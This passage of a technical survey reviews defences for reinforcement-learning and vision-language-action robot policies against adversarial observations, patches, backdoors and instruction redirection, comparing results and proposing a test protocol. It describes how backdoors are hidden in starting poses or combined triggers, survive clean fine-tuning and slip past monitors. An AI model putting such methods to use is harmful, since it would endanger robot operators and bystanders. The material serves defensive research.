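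The permitted set also limits what the policy can learn to resist. A sticker or a trigger word is far outside a set of tiny changes, so this training would probably leave a backdoor in place. If the set did include the trigger, training would reward the adversary for finding it, much as Plan2Cleanse rewards its search.

### Small changes in action, large losses in return

The simplest defence trains the policy to act almost the same on every observation in $B(s)$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues justify it with a bound on the return that the worst adversary can take away:

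$$\max_s\big[V(s) - \tilde V(s)\big] \le 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}\ \max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

Here $V$ and $\tilde V$ are the expected returns without and with the attack, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound multiplies the total variation distance by about 19,800, but the loss can never exceed 200. The bound is therefore informative only if every permitted change shifts the action distribution by less than about 1%.

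Zhang, Chen and colleagues modified PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to penalize the largest shift in the intended action that a permitted change to the observation can cause, relative to the policy's normal randomness. If a motor command has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the worst permitted observation shifts it by 0.2, the penalty is ½ × (0.2/0.1)² = 2. On a simulated humanoid, their method, SA-PPO, raised the return under the strongest of five attacks from 884 to 6,074. Attacking half the steps during training, as earlier work had done, produced a policy with a return of 234 even without an attack, compared with 5,271 for ordinary PPO.

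But a small change in action can still cause a large loss. Suppose an arm can carry a glass either 1 cm or 10 cm from the edge of a table, and an attacker can shift its path by 4 cm. Halving the shift to 2 cm doesn't make the 1 cm path safe, while the 10 cm path is safe even with the full shift. The penalty only reduces the shift. To choose the safer path, the policy has to learn what happens after the shift.

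### Learning with an adversary and a memory

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a small grid world where the policy is a lookup table, so a neural network cannot be the cause. The agent always reaches its goal without an attack, but it repeatedly walks into traps when the adversary can report a neighbouring square instead of the true one. A policy with eight internal memory states, which can compare each report with earlier ones, almost eliminates the harm.

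Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) extends this to larger problems. It holds the policy fixed while training the adversary to reduce the return, then holds the adversary fixed while training the policy to do well against it. It repeats these two steps. The policy has an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries information forward from earlier steps in the episode.

The table gives the return under the most damaging of six kinds of attack, including adversaries trained against the finished policy. Each figure comes from the median of 21 trained agents.

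| Simulated body | PPO | SA-PPO | ATLA, no memory | ATLA, memory | ATLA, memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

The negative returns for PPO mean that the adversary made the robot run backwards. Memory improved ATLA on every task but did little for PPO trained without an adversary, whose return under attack was still −513 on Ant and −886 on HalfCheetah.

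Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that ATLA beats SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker even without memory, but in their own results SA-PPO does better. With memory, ATLA does lead on those two tasks, though by less than the spread between episodes. SA-PPO's penalty works better on Ant, where an adversary can alter 111 readings, compared with 11 to 17 on the other tasks. Combining the penalty with ATLA gave the best result on every task, which makes sense because the penalty steadies the network while the adversary exposes risky plans.

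### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training an adversary roughly doubles the number of steps the defender has to simulate. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) reduced this extra simulation with PA-ATLA, which trains against an attacker that learns more efficiently. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) removed the learned attacker.

Their method, WocaR-RL, trains a second value function that estimates the return under the worst attack:

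$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a'\in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a')\Big]$$

$A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions that an attacker could cause in the next state $s'$ by altering the observation. Suppose the current reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the policy's intended next action is worth 10. If an attacker could instead cause an action worth 2, the worst-case value is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, compared with 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 without the attack. Training passes this lower value back to earlier steps, so the policy learns to avoid the edge of the table long before reaching it.

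WocaR-RL finds $A_{\mathrm{adv}}$ by bounding the network's outputs over all permitted observations. It then trains the policy to increase both its ordinary and worst-case values, with a smoothness penalty weighted more heavily in states where the choice of action matters most. On Walker, its reward under the strongest attack was 20% higher than PA-ATLA's, and it used about half the training samples and running time. The PA-ATLA agent had learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspect is a sign that it overfitted to its training attacker.

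The estimate comes from a trained network that only approximates the worst-case value, so it is not a certificate. The method also has the loose bounds of set-based verification, so it would be hard to apply to a VLA model.

### Attacks that change slowly

An adversary in these methods may push the observation left at one step and right at the next. A tilted camera or a slow drift does not behave like that. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, add a limit on how fast the perturbation $p_t$ may change:

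$$\lVert p_t\rVert \le \epsilon, \qquad \lVert p_{t+1} - p_t\rVert \le \bar\epsilon$$

They usually set $\bar\epsilon$ to ε/5, so an attacker needs at least ten steps to go from one extreme to the other. If $\bar\epsilon$ is 2ε or more, the second limit has no effect.

Every slow attack is also allowed as a fast one, so the best fast attack must do at least as much damage as the best slow one. In the experiments, however, slow attacks did more damage to a WocaR-RL agent, and its performance recovered as Liang and colleagues relaxed the second limit. They explain that the limit narrows the search, which makes a strong attack easier to find. So even training against the finished agent had not produced the worst fast attack. Returns under a "strongest" learned attack, including those in the ATLA table, may therefore overstate robustness.

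Their defence, GRAD, keeps a population of policies and a population of adversaries. Each round has three parts:

1. Play every policy against every adversary and find the equilibrium, the mixture of each population from which neither side gains by switching.
2. Train a new policy against the mixture of adversaries and add it to the population.
3. Train a new adversary against the mixture of policies and add it too.

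In alternating training, a policy that trains only against the latest adversary could keep changing sides. If the adversary pushes left, the policy learns to lean right, and the adversary then switches to pushing right. The populations prevent this because the policy trains against a mixture of adversaries and has to handle pushes in both directions.

On five simulated robots, GRAD's average return under slow attacks on the observations was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. The alternatives included a version of PA-ATLA trained against slow attacks, so such training doesn't fully explain the gain. Liang and colleagues trained new attackers against every finished agent. GRAD also led when attackers altered the actions, by 17% for fast attacks and 40% for slow ones on the humanoid. Without an attack, it performed about as well as the other methods.

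GRAD has a convergence proof for tasks with a fixed number of discrete actions, but all five test tasks have continuous actions. It can need several rounds of training, and Liang and colleagues leave camera images and real-world tests to future work. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) aims to make alternating training more efficient. It notes that such training has used only on-policy algorithms, which learn only from fresh experience, and proposes an off-policy version that can reuse old experience.

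Training against an adversary cannot restore information that the attacker has removed, which may be why it barely helped against Franzmeyer and colleagues' believable false episodes.

### One fixed pattern against cloned policies

In *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?*, Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested universal perturbations, the slowest-changing attack possible, in which the attacker adds the same faint pattern to every camera image. The pattern changed each colour value by at most a sixteenth of its range. They tested five kinds of behaviour-cloned policy on three simulated tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can to a bin and fitting a square nut onto a rod. The table gives success rates over 150 episodes, without a pattern and with one made for the specific policy being tested.

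| Policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 0.97 → 0.07 | 0.76 → 0.00 | 0.50 → 0.00 |
| LSTM-GMM, with memory | 0.95 → 0.00 | 0.90 → 0.05 | 0.51 → 0.00 |
| Implicit behaviour cloning | 0.76 → 0.69 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.01 |
| Diffusion Policy | 1.00 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 0.00 | 0.96 → 0.01 |
| VQ-BeT, a transformer | 1.00 → 0.41 | 0.97 → 0.01 | 0.59 → 0.02 |

Implicit behaviour cloning, which searches for the action with the best score instead of predicting one directly, was robust on Lift. Its results on the other tasks can't be used to judge its robustness, because it almost never succeeded on them even without an attack. The policy with memory did as badly as plain behaviour cloning, which is consistent with the finding that memory without adversarial training helped PPO little.

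An attacker may not need the policy's weights. On the Can task, Diffusion Policy succeeded 99% of the time under random noise but never under an adversarial pattern made on a separately trained copy. On the Lift task, the same kind of attack lowered success only from 100% to 97%. Kalra and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks partly to Lift's larger margin for error. Diffusion Policy is still vulnerable on Lift, where a pattern made with its actual weights cut success to 47%.

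They leave defences to future work and point out that the adversarial methods from reinforcement learning don't carry over directly, because those methods need a reward and repeated practice.

### Hardening the vision encoder

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, avoid the need for a reward by training the vision encoder alone. They introduced the EDPA patch, one of those used to test RECLAIM, along with a defence against it. The defence fine-tunes a copy *E* of the original encoder $E_0$ to minimise

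$$\tfrac12\big\lVert E(v) - E_0(v)\big\rVert^2 + \tfrac12\big\lVert E(v\oplus\delta) - E_0(v)\big\rVert^2$$

where *v* is a clean image and $v\oplus\delta$ is the same image with a patch. The first term keeps the features of clean images as they were. The second pulls the features of patched images towards those of the clean version. The patch evolves during training and restarts from random values every 1,000 steps, so the encoder meets many different patches. The rest of the VLA model doesn't change, and the defence adds no computation while the robot works.

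The table gives OpenVLA's success rates in LIBERO before and after this fine-tuning, converted from the failure rates that Xu and colleagues report.

| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 86% → 82% | 88% → 83% | 73% → 77% | 52% → 51% |
| EDPA patch | 0% → 61% | 0% → 41% | 0% → 26% | 0% → 9% |
| UPA patch | 1% → 53% | 8% → 56% | 1% → 32% | 0% → 13% |
| UADA patch | 1% → 35% | 8% → 41% | 1% → 8% | 0% → 3% |

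Some of the protection extends to patches from other attacks, but little remains on the Long suite. The average under the EDPA patch is 34%, compared with about 54% for RECLAIM on the same model. However, the two teams made their patches separately, and RECLAIM slows the robot down.

The objective doesn't include actions or return, so it weights every image equally. An error in the features matters little while the arm crosses empty space, but the same error during a grasp can make the episode fail. WocaR-RL's penalty, by contrast, gives more weight to important states.

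### Moving the defence to another task

Repeating this fine-tuning for every new task takes a lot of compute. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a defence learned on some tasks protects a policy trained for another. They calculate how much adversarial fine-tuning changed each of the encoder's weights, then add those changes to the weights of the new policy's encoder. This needs no attacked images of the new task, but both encoders must have the same architecture and starting weights.

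Averaging the updates from two tasks worked less well than using the better one alone. The two updates pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, so their average was shorter than either, 7.8 compared with a mean length of 10.6. Zhang, Yang and colleagues keep the direction of the average but restore the length:

$$\Delta = \frac{\tfrac12\big(\lVert\Delta_1\rVert + \lVert\Delta_2\rVert\big)}{\lVert\bar\Delta\rVert}\,\bar\Delta$$

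Here $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the two updates and $\bar\Delta$ is their average. The formula multiplies the average by 1.35. Using a factor of 2 instead of 1.35 lowered success with and without patches.

The experiments applied updates from the Spatial and Object suites to OpenVLA-OFT policies for Goal and Long, with EDPA patches in both camera views. An adaptive patch is made anew against the defended policy. Each success rate comes from 500 simulated episodes.

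| Encoder | Goal, original patch | Goal, adaptive patch | Long, original patch | Long, adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 22.2% | 22.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Update from Spatial alone | 87.2% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 34.6% |
| Plain average of two updates | 76.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 28.6% |
| Average with restored length | 95.4% | 81.2% | 79.4% | 46.6% |
| Fine-tuned on the task itself | 96.2% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

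A defence can look much stronger when tested with old patches than with adaptive ones. With adaptive patches on Long, even the policy fine-tuned on its own task lost almost half its success rate. The transferred update did slightly better there, but the 2.8-point gap could be chance. Without patches, the transferred update lowered success rates by at most 0.8 points on these two suites, though it lowered π0's by about 5 points on Long.

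The transferred update protects only against the kinds of attack that the source training covered. When Zhang, Yang and colleagues used updates trained on EDPA patches to defend OpenVLA against AGSD, an attack on the model's attention, OpenVLA's task success rate was 2.0% on Goal and 0.8% on Long. With updates from SARF, a different fine-tuning method, the rates were 71.8% and 43.2%.

They also ran π0 on a real arm with printed EDPA patches. The four tasks were picking and placing, opening a drawer, stacking a cube and a longer sequence, with 100 trials per task and condition. Average success fell from 68.0% without a patch to 20.3% with one. The transferred update raised it to 45.8%, and fine-tuning on the task itself raised it to 48.5%. An update from a single other task raised it to only 27.5% on average, so reusing an update from one task looks much less effective on hardware than in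 simulation.

The real-robot tests didn't include adaptive attacks, which lowered success considerably in simulation. Zhang, Yang and colleagues also don't report how the defended policies performed on the real arm without a patch, so it is unknown whether the defence itself lowers performance there.

### Whole episodes or single images?

| Method | What training reduces | Counts later steps? | Tested on |
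|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO and related methods | The largest change in action at each state | No | Simulated bodies, Atari |
| ATLA | Return lost to a learned adversary | Yes | Simulated bodies |
| WocaR-RL | Estimated worst-case loss of return | Yes | Simulated bodies, Atari |
| GRAD | Return lost to a population of adversaries | Yes | Simulated bodies |
| Encoder fine-tuning | The change in image features | No | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 |
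| Transferred update | The same, on other tasks | No | The same models, and a real arm |

The ATLA experiments compare the two approaches on simulated robots. Neither SA-PPO nor ATLA with memory was better on all four tasks, and combining them worked better than either alone. The VLA papers in the table only compare ways of hardening the encoder, so they don't show whether a VLA model would gain as much from an adversary that plans over the episode.

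Testing this in simulation would be slow but possible. SA-PPO trained on Hopper for 2 million steps. OpenVLA takes 321 milliseconds per prediction, so it would need about a week to predict that many actions. Alternating with an adversary would double this to about two weeks, not counting the simulator or the weight updates. A model with the same prediction time that executes 25 actions per prediction would need only about 14 hours. A harder task might need many more steps, but the defender could start from a cloned policy with a hardened encoder, so the adversary would only have to expose the plans that are still risky.

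## What current tests leave unsolved

Teams usually test a defence on their own choice of policy, attack and measure, so their results are hard to compare. A shared benchmark holds these choices fixed. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran nine attacks on three VLA models (OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast) across four LIBERO suites, and ran three of the attacks on a real robot arm.

### Nine attacks, three models

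The benchmark defines the attack success rate in three ways, depending on the attacker's aim. The untargeted rate is the share of episodes in which the task fails, the static rate is the share in which the arm stays still, and the targeted rate is the share in which the robot performs a sequence of actions the attacker chose.

Test results depend heavily on the model attacked. RoboGCG, an attack on the instruction, had a success rate of 79% on OpenVLA, 7% on SpatialVLA and 0% on π0-fast. A useless defence would look perfect if tested only against RoboGCG on π0-fast. OpenVLA, which supplies much of the evidence on VLA defences, was the easiest of the three to attack.

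The untargeted rate also includes ordinary failures. On the real arm, a printed patch had an untargeted rate of 42.5%. But a backdoored version of the same model failed 40% of the time with no trigger present, so the patch may have caused very few of the failures. Li, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't always tell whether the attack caused a failure.

They tried a few defences, all against one backdoor on OpenVLA in simulation:

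| Defence | Targeted attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
| Random noise on the image | 75.6% |
| Random changes to the instruction | 75.6% |
| A language model that screens instructions | 54.7% |
| The screening model plus image noise | 56.0% |
| A protective sentence added to the instruction | 0% |

The protective sentence also reduced the clean success rate to 0%. Every defence in this table processes only the current image or instruction, without comparing successive observations or actions. The benchmark therefore includes attacks that could be used to test a trajectory-level defence, but no results for one.

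### Ten defences side by side

| Defence | Access needed | Attack tested | Adaptive attack | Real-robot trials | Cost without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUPID | Demonstrations, weights, trial runs | None, only flawed data | None | Yes | Varies; strict filtering hurts precise tasks |
| Robust Behavior Cloning | Training process, estimate of the corrupted share | Corrupted actions | None | None | Not reported as a number |
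| COPA | Training process, discrete actions | Proof covers any poisoning within the budget | Covered by the proof | None | 15% to 20% of return |
| Sentinel | Sampled action chunks, successful episodes | None, only ordinary failures | None | 20 | Stops 10% to 14% of successful episodes |
| Visual–proprioceptive consistency | Vision encoder, joint readings, calibrated camera | Patches | Yes, one suite | 20 per condition | At most 3 points of success |
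| TrustVLA | Internal features, clean episodes | Visible backdoor triggers | Yes, one suite | 30 per task, two tasks | No false alarms in 4,000 episodes |
| PolicyGuard | States and actions, 20,000 clean episodes | Backdoors in games | Yes, three games | None | Flags 10% of clean steps on Pong |
| Latent Policy Barrier | Expert data, policy, trial runs | None, only random disturbances | None | 40 per condition | None; success rose |
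| GRAD | Simulator with rewards | Altered observations and actions | Yes | None | About the same return as other methods |
| Transferred encoder update | Encoders with the same starting weights | Patches | Yes, in simulation | 400 per condition | Up to 5 points in simulation; not reported on the arm |

No row in the table combines an adaptive attack with a physical robot. The last column mixes success, return and false alarms, so it can't be used to rank the defences.

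### A backdoor that outlasts fine-tuning

People who download a policy usually fine-tune it on their own demonstrations, but clean data does not always overwrite hidden behaviour. After clean fine-tuning, the BadVLA backdoor's attack success rate on OpenVLA was only 31.7%, whereas INFUSE, another backdoor tested by Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) in *Inject Once Survive Later*, still had a rate of 95.3%. On a real arm, the rates were 36.6% for BadVLA and 79.8% for INFUSE.

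The real-arm policies were weak to begin with. Even without the trigger, the INFUSE policy succeeded in only 28.3% of trials, about the same as an unpoisoned one. On the task of putting an object in a box, the trigger cut its success from 18% to 2%. Zhou and colleagues measure this relative to the unpoisoned policy, which also succeeded 18% of the time:

$$\left(1 - \frac{2}{18}\right)\times\frac{18}{18} \approx 89\%$$

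The benchmark's untargeted rate would be 98% for the same result and 82% for the unpoisoned policy. The relative measure is fairer, but its 89% still corresponds to a drop in success rate of only 16 percentage points.

Zhou and colleagues also compressed the images, added noise to them, and reset up to 20% of the model's modules. Attack success never fell below 87.5%. TrustVLA did much better against INFUSE, but it relies on finding the trigger in the image.

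### A trigger in the starting pose

Defences that search images for a trigger rely on it being visible in the scene, and those that check images against joint readings rely on the attack making the two disagree. *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) challenges both assumptions with a trigger that is only a slight change in the arm's starting pose.

The tests covered five policies on five real tasks, with 100 trials per task. Attack success ranged from 89.5% to 98.3%, while clean success fell by less than 4 percentage points. Compressing the images to half quality still left attack success at 86%. The tests didn't include a defence that uses the arm's state or its history.

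A check such as Wang and colleagues' would probably detect nothing wrong, because the arm really is in the position the camera and joint sensors report. PolicyGuard is more likely to detect the change because it includes the state, but a small change of pose may lie well within normal variation. Moving the arm to a verified reference pose before each episode is a simple precaution, but it may not be enough, because Guo and colleagues assume an attacker who maintains the robot and might be able to alter the reference as well. Testing the policy from many nearby poses before deployment would help find the backdoor.

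In LIBERO, the attack was no more effective than visible triggers, with attack success rates from 43% to 90%. Some of these figures are hard to interpret. On the Long suite, Guo and colleagues report an attack success rate of 45.7% against a policy that failed 51.7% of its episodes even without the trigger. Unless their measure leaves out some failures, this result is not evidence that the trigger did any harm.

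### Backdoors that need several conditions at once

Searching for a backdoor trigger before deployment works best if each part of the trigger has some effect on its own. If the backdoor requires a combination of conditions, there is far more to search. With 1,000 candidate words, 50 objects and 20 starting poses, a defender can test each one separately in 1,070 episodes, but testing every combination of one word, one object and one pose would take a million. A tree search such as Plan2Cleanse normally narrows this down by building on partial successes, which it cannot do if incomplete combinations have no effect.

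*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) studies backdoors of this kind, including some that an extra condition in the instruction can suppress. With two of the three designs, SmolVLA's predictions matched the attacker's target in 63% to 71% of cases when every condition was met. When the suppressing condition was present, they never matched it, even though the physical trigger remained. An outlier detector flagged 1% to 18% of triggered cases, compared with 96% to 98% for State Backdoor. The third design was less selective, activating on one of two datasets about as often when only some conditions were met (46%) as when all were (43%).

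Two other tests flagged both suppressible designs on the same data. One repeats a triggered input and checks for the same response, and the other compares the distribution of actions with and without the trigger. But both start from inputs that already contain the full combination, so they can confirm a suspected backdoor but would not help a defender find an unknown one.

The evidence is preliminary. Syeda and Elmahallawy poisoned 20% of the demonstrations and scored the policy on 100 recorded frames, mostly by the first action it predicted. On a physical arm, they ran scripted movements instead of a poisoned policy. With OpenVLA in LIBERO, the two suppressible designs reached only 24% to 50%.

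### Completing the wrong task

Many monitors check for signs of trouble, such as erratic motion, unfamiliar states or a lack of progress. A robot that competently does the wrong thing may show none of these. In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) tested instructions that still read like the original command but led the robot to a different goal, such as putting a bowl on a plate instead of the stove. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot reached the attacker's goal and failed the original task.

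Changing an average of about three characters was enough for attack success rates above 90% on seven of nine VLA models. These rates cover only episodes in which the policy could complete both tasks when asked directly. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task on direct request in 69.4% of episodes, so its attack success rate of 91.8% corresponds to at most

$$0.694 \times 0.918 \approx 64\%$$

of all episodes.

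STAC and PolicyGuard would probably miss this, because the motion is normal for the other task. Cleaning up the instruction is more promising. On π0.5, correcting the spelling reduced attack success from 95.1% to 31.8%. Replacing the instruction with the nearest command from a list of known tasks reduced it to 7.4% and preserved 94.2% of clean success, but a robot that accepts free-form requests has no such list. The filter also needs to be tested against attackers who know how it works. It would not stop a backdoor with a visible trigger. In *AttackVLA*, a backdoor that used both a visible trigger and a trigger phrase made a real arm carry out the attacker's whole sequence in 50% of trials.

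### Unsafe motion on the way to success

A LIBERO episode can count as a success even if the arm's motion would have endangered someone on the way. Suppose a robot must stay at least 10 cm from a person's hand. It keeps 40 cm away for 199 steps and comes within 3 cm for one. The average distance is 39.8 cm and the task succeeds. A rule that applies throughout the episode has to use the worst step instead:

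$$\rho = \min_t\,(d_t - d_{\min}) = 3 - 10 = -7\ \text{cm}$$

Here $d_t$ is the distance at step *t*, $d_{\min}$ is the limit, and a negative margin ρ means that the robot broke the rule.

Li and colleagues describe such evaluations in their survey of VLA safety. SAFE-SMART, a benchmark for driving and navigation, checks recorded trajectories against written safety requirements. It first translates the requirements into signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how measurements may change over time. Another benchmark lowers a robot's score for each violation during the task. CostNav, which evaluates navigation, considers behaviour such as turning so sharply that the robot could spill what it is carrying.

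Measures like these matter for defences as well as attacks, because a repaired image or a corrected action may get the bowl onto the plate by a dangerous route. The success rates in the table of defences don't measure this danger, and would be the same if the arm had brushed past someone's hand each time.

### Why separate results don't combine

The same attack can have very different success rates in different papers. On OpenVLA, BadVLA's success rate was 98% to 100% in the shared benchmark, 59% to 74% on Guo and colleagues' real arm, and 31.7% after Zhou and colleagues' clean fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues reported 93.2% for *SilentDrift*, but Syeda and Elmahallawy measured 0% when they reproduced it on SmolVLA. Their reproduction used a different model and different tasks, and relied mainly on the first predicted action, which a slow drift may barely change. Any claim that a defence halves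 an attack's success therefore needs a baseline from the same experiment.

Combining defences helps only if they fail on different attacks. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their misses are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks, and an adaptive attacker will look for those. False alarms accumulate more reliably, and two detectors that each flag 5% of clean episodes will together flag almost 10% if their errors are independent.

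Defences can also interfere with each other. Adding noise to images makes the sampled actions vary more, which changes the distances STAC measures and invalidates its threshold. Masking part of the image may make a later detector treat a clean scene as unfamiliar. A strict data filter can remove the rare examples of recovery that a robot needs after an attack. The defender has to calibrate and test the defences together.

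### A test protocol

A comparison of trajectory-level defences should meet six requirements:

1. The attacker has the same budget against every defence: the same access, number of poisoned episodes, patch size and number of attempts. Syeda and Elmahallawy poisoned 20% of the data for their own attacks but kept two earlier ones at their published 2%, so the comparison partly measures the budgets.
2. The attacker knows the defence and optimises against the complete system, including its response to an alarm. The transferred encoder update, for example, protected much less against adaptive patches than against old ones.
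3. False alarms are counted by episode. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of clean episodes contain one, the tester needs about 300 clean episodes without any.
4. A single-frame control gets the same computing time. If a monitor spends 8 milliseconds on each of 16 frames, the control gets 128 milliseconds for the current frame, perhaps with a larger network. Otherwise extra computation could explain the improvement.
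5. An ablation removes only the information from earlier steps, for instance by replacing past frames with copies of the current one. RECLAIM's ablation changed several things at once.
6. Physical trials cover the policy with and without the defence, both clean and under attack, and the results include confidence intervals. Using the same starting positions in all four conditions makes the comparison more precise.

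### Ten successes in twenty trials

A robot that succeeds in 10 of 20 trials has an observed success rate $\hat p$ of 0.5. The Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.596 \pm 0.239}{1.192}$$

If a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 30% to 70%. If a defence raises the count to 14 of 20, the interval is 48% to 85%. The defence's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 10-point drop in the success rate to a 45-point gain.

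Twenty trials per condition are enough to detect a very large effect. Wang and colleagues' defence raised success under attack from 5 to 16 of 20, and the confidence intervals for those two rates do not overlap. A tester needs about 93 trials per condition for an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70%. At 30 seconds per trial, the four conditions then take 372 trials and about three hours of arm time, not counting resets. These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If one camera position or one printed patch affects them all, the true uncertainty is larger, so the tester should spread the trials over several setups.
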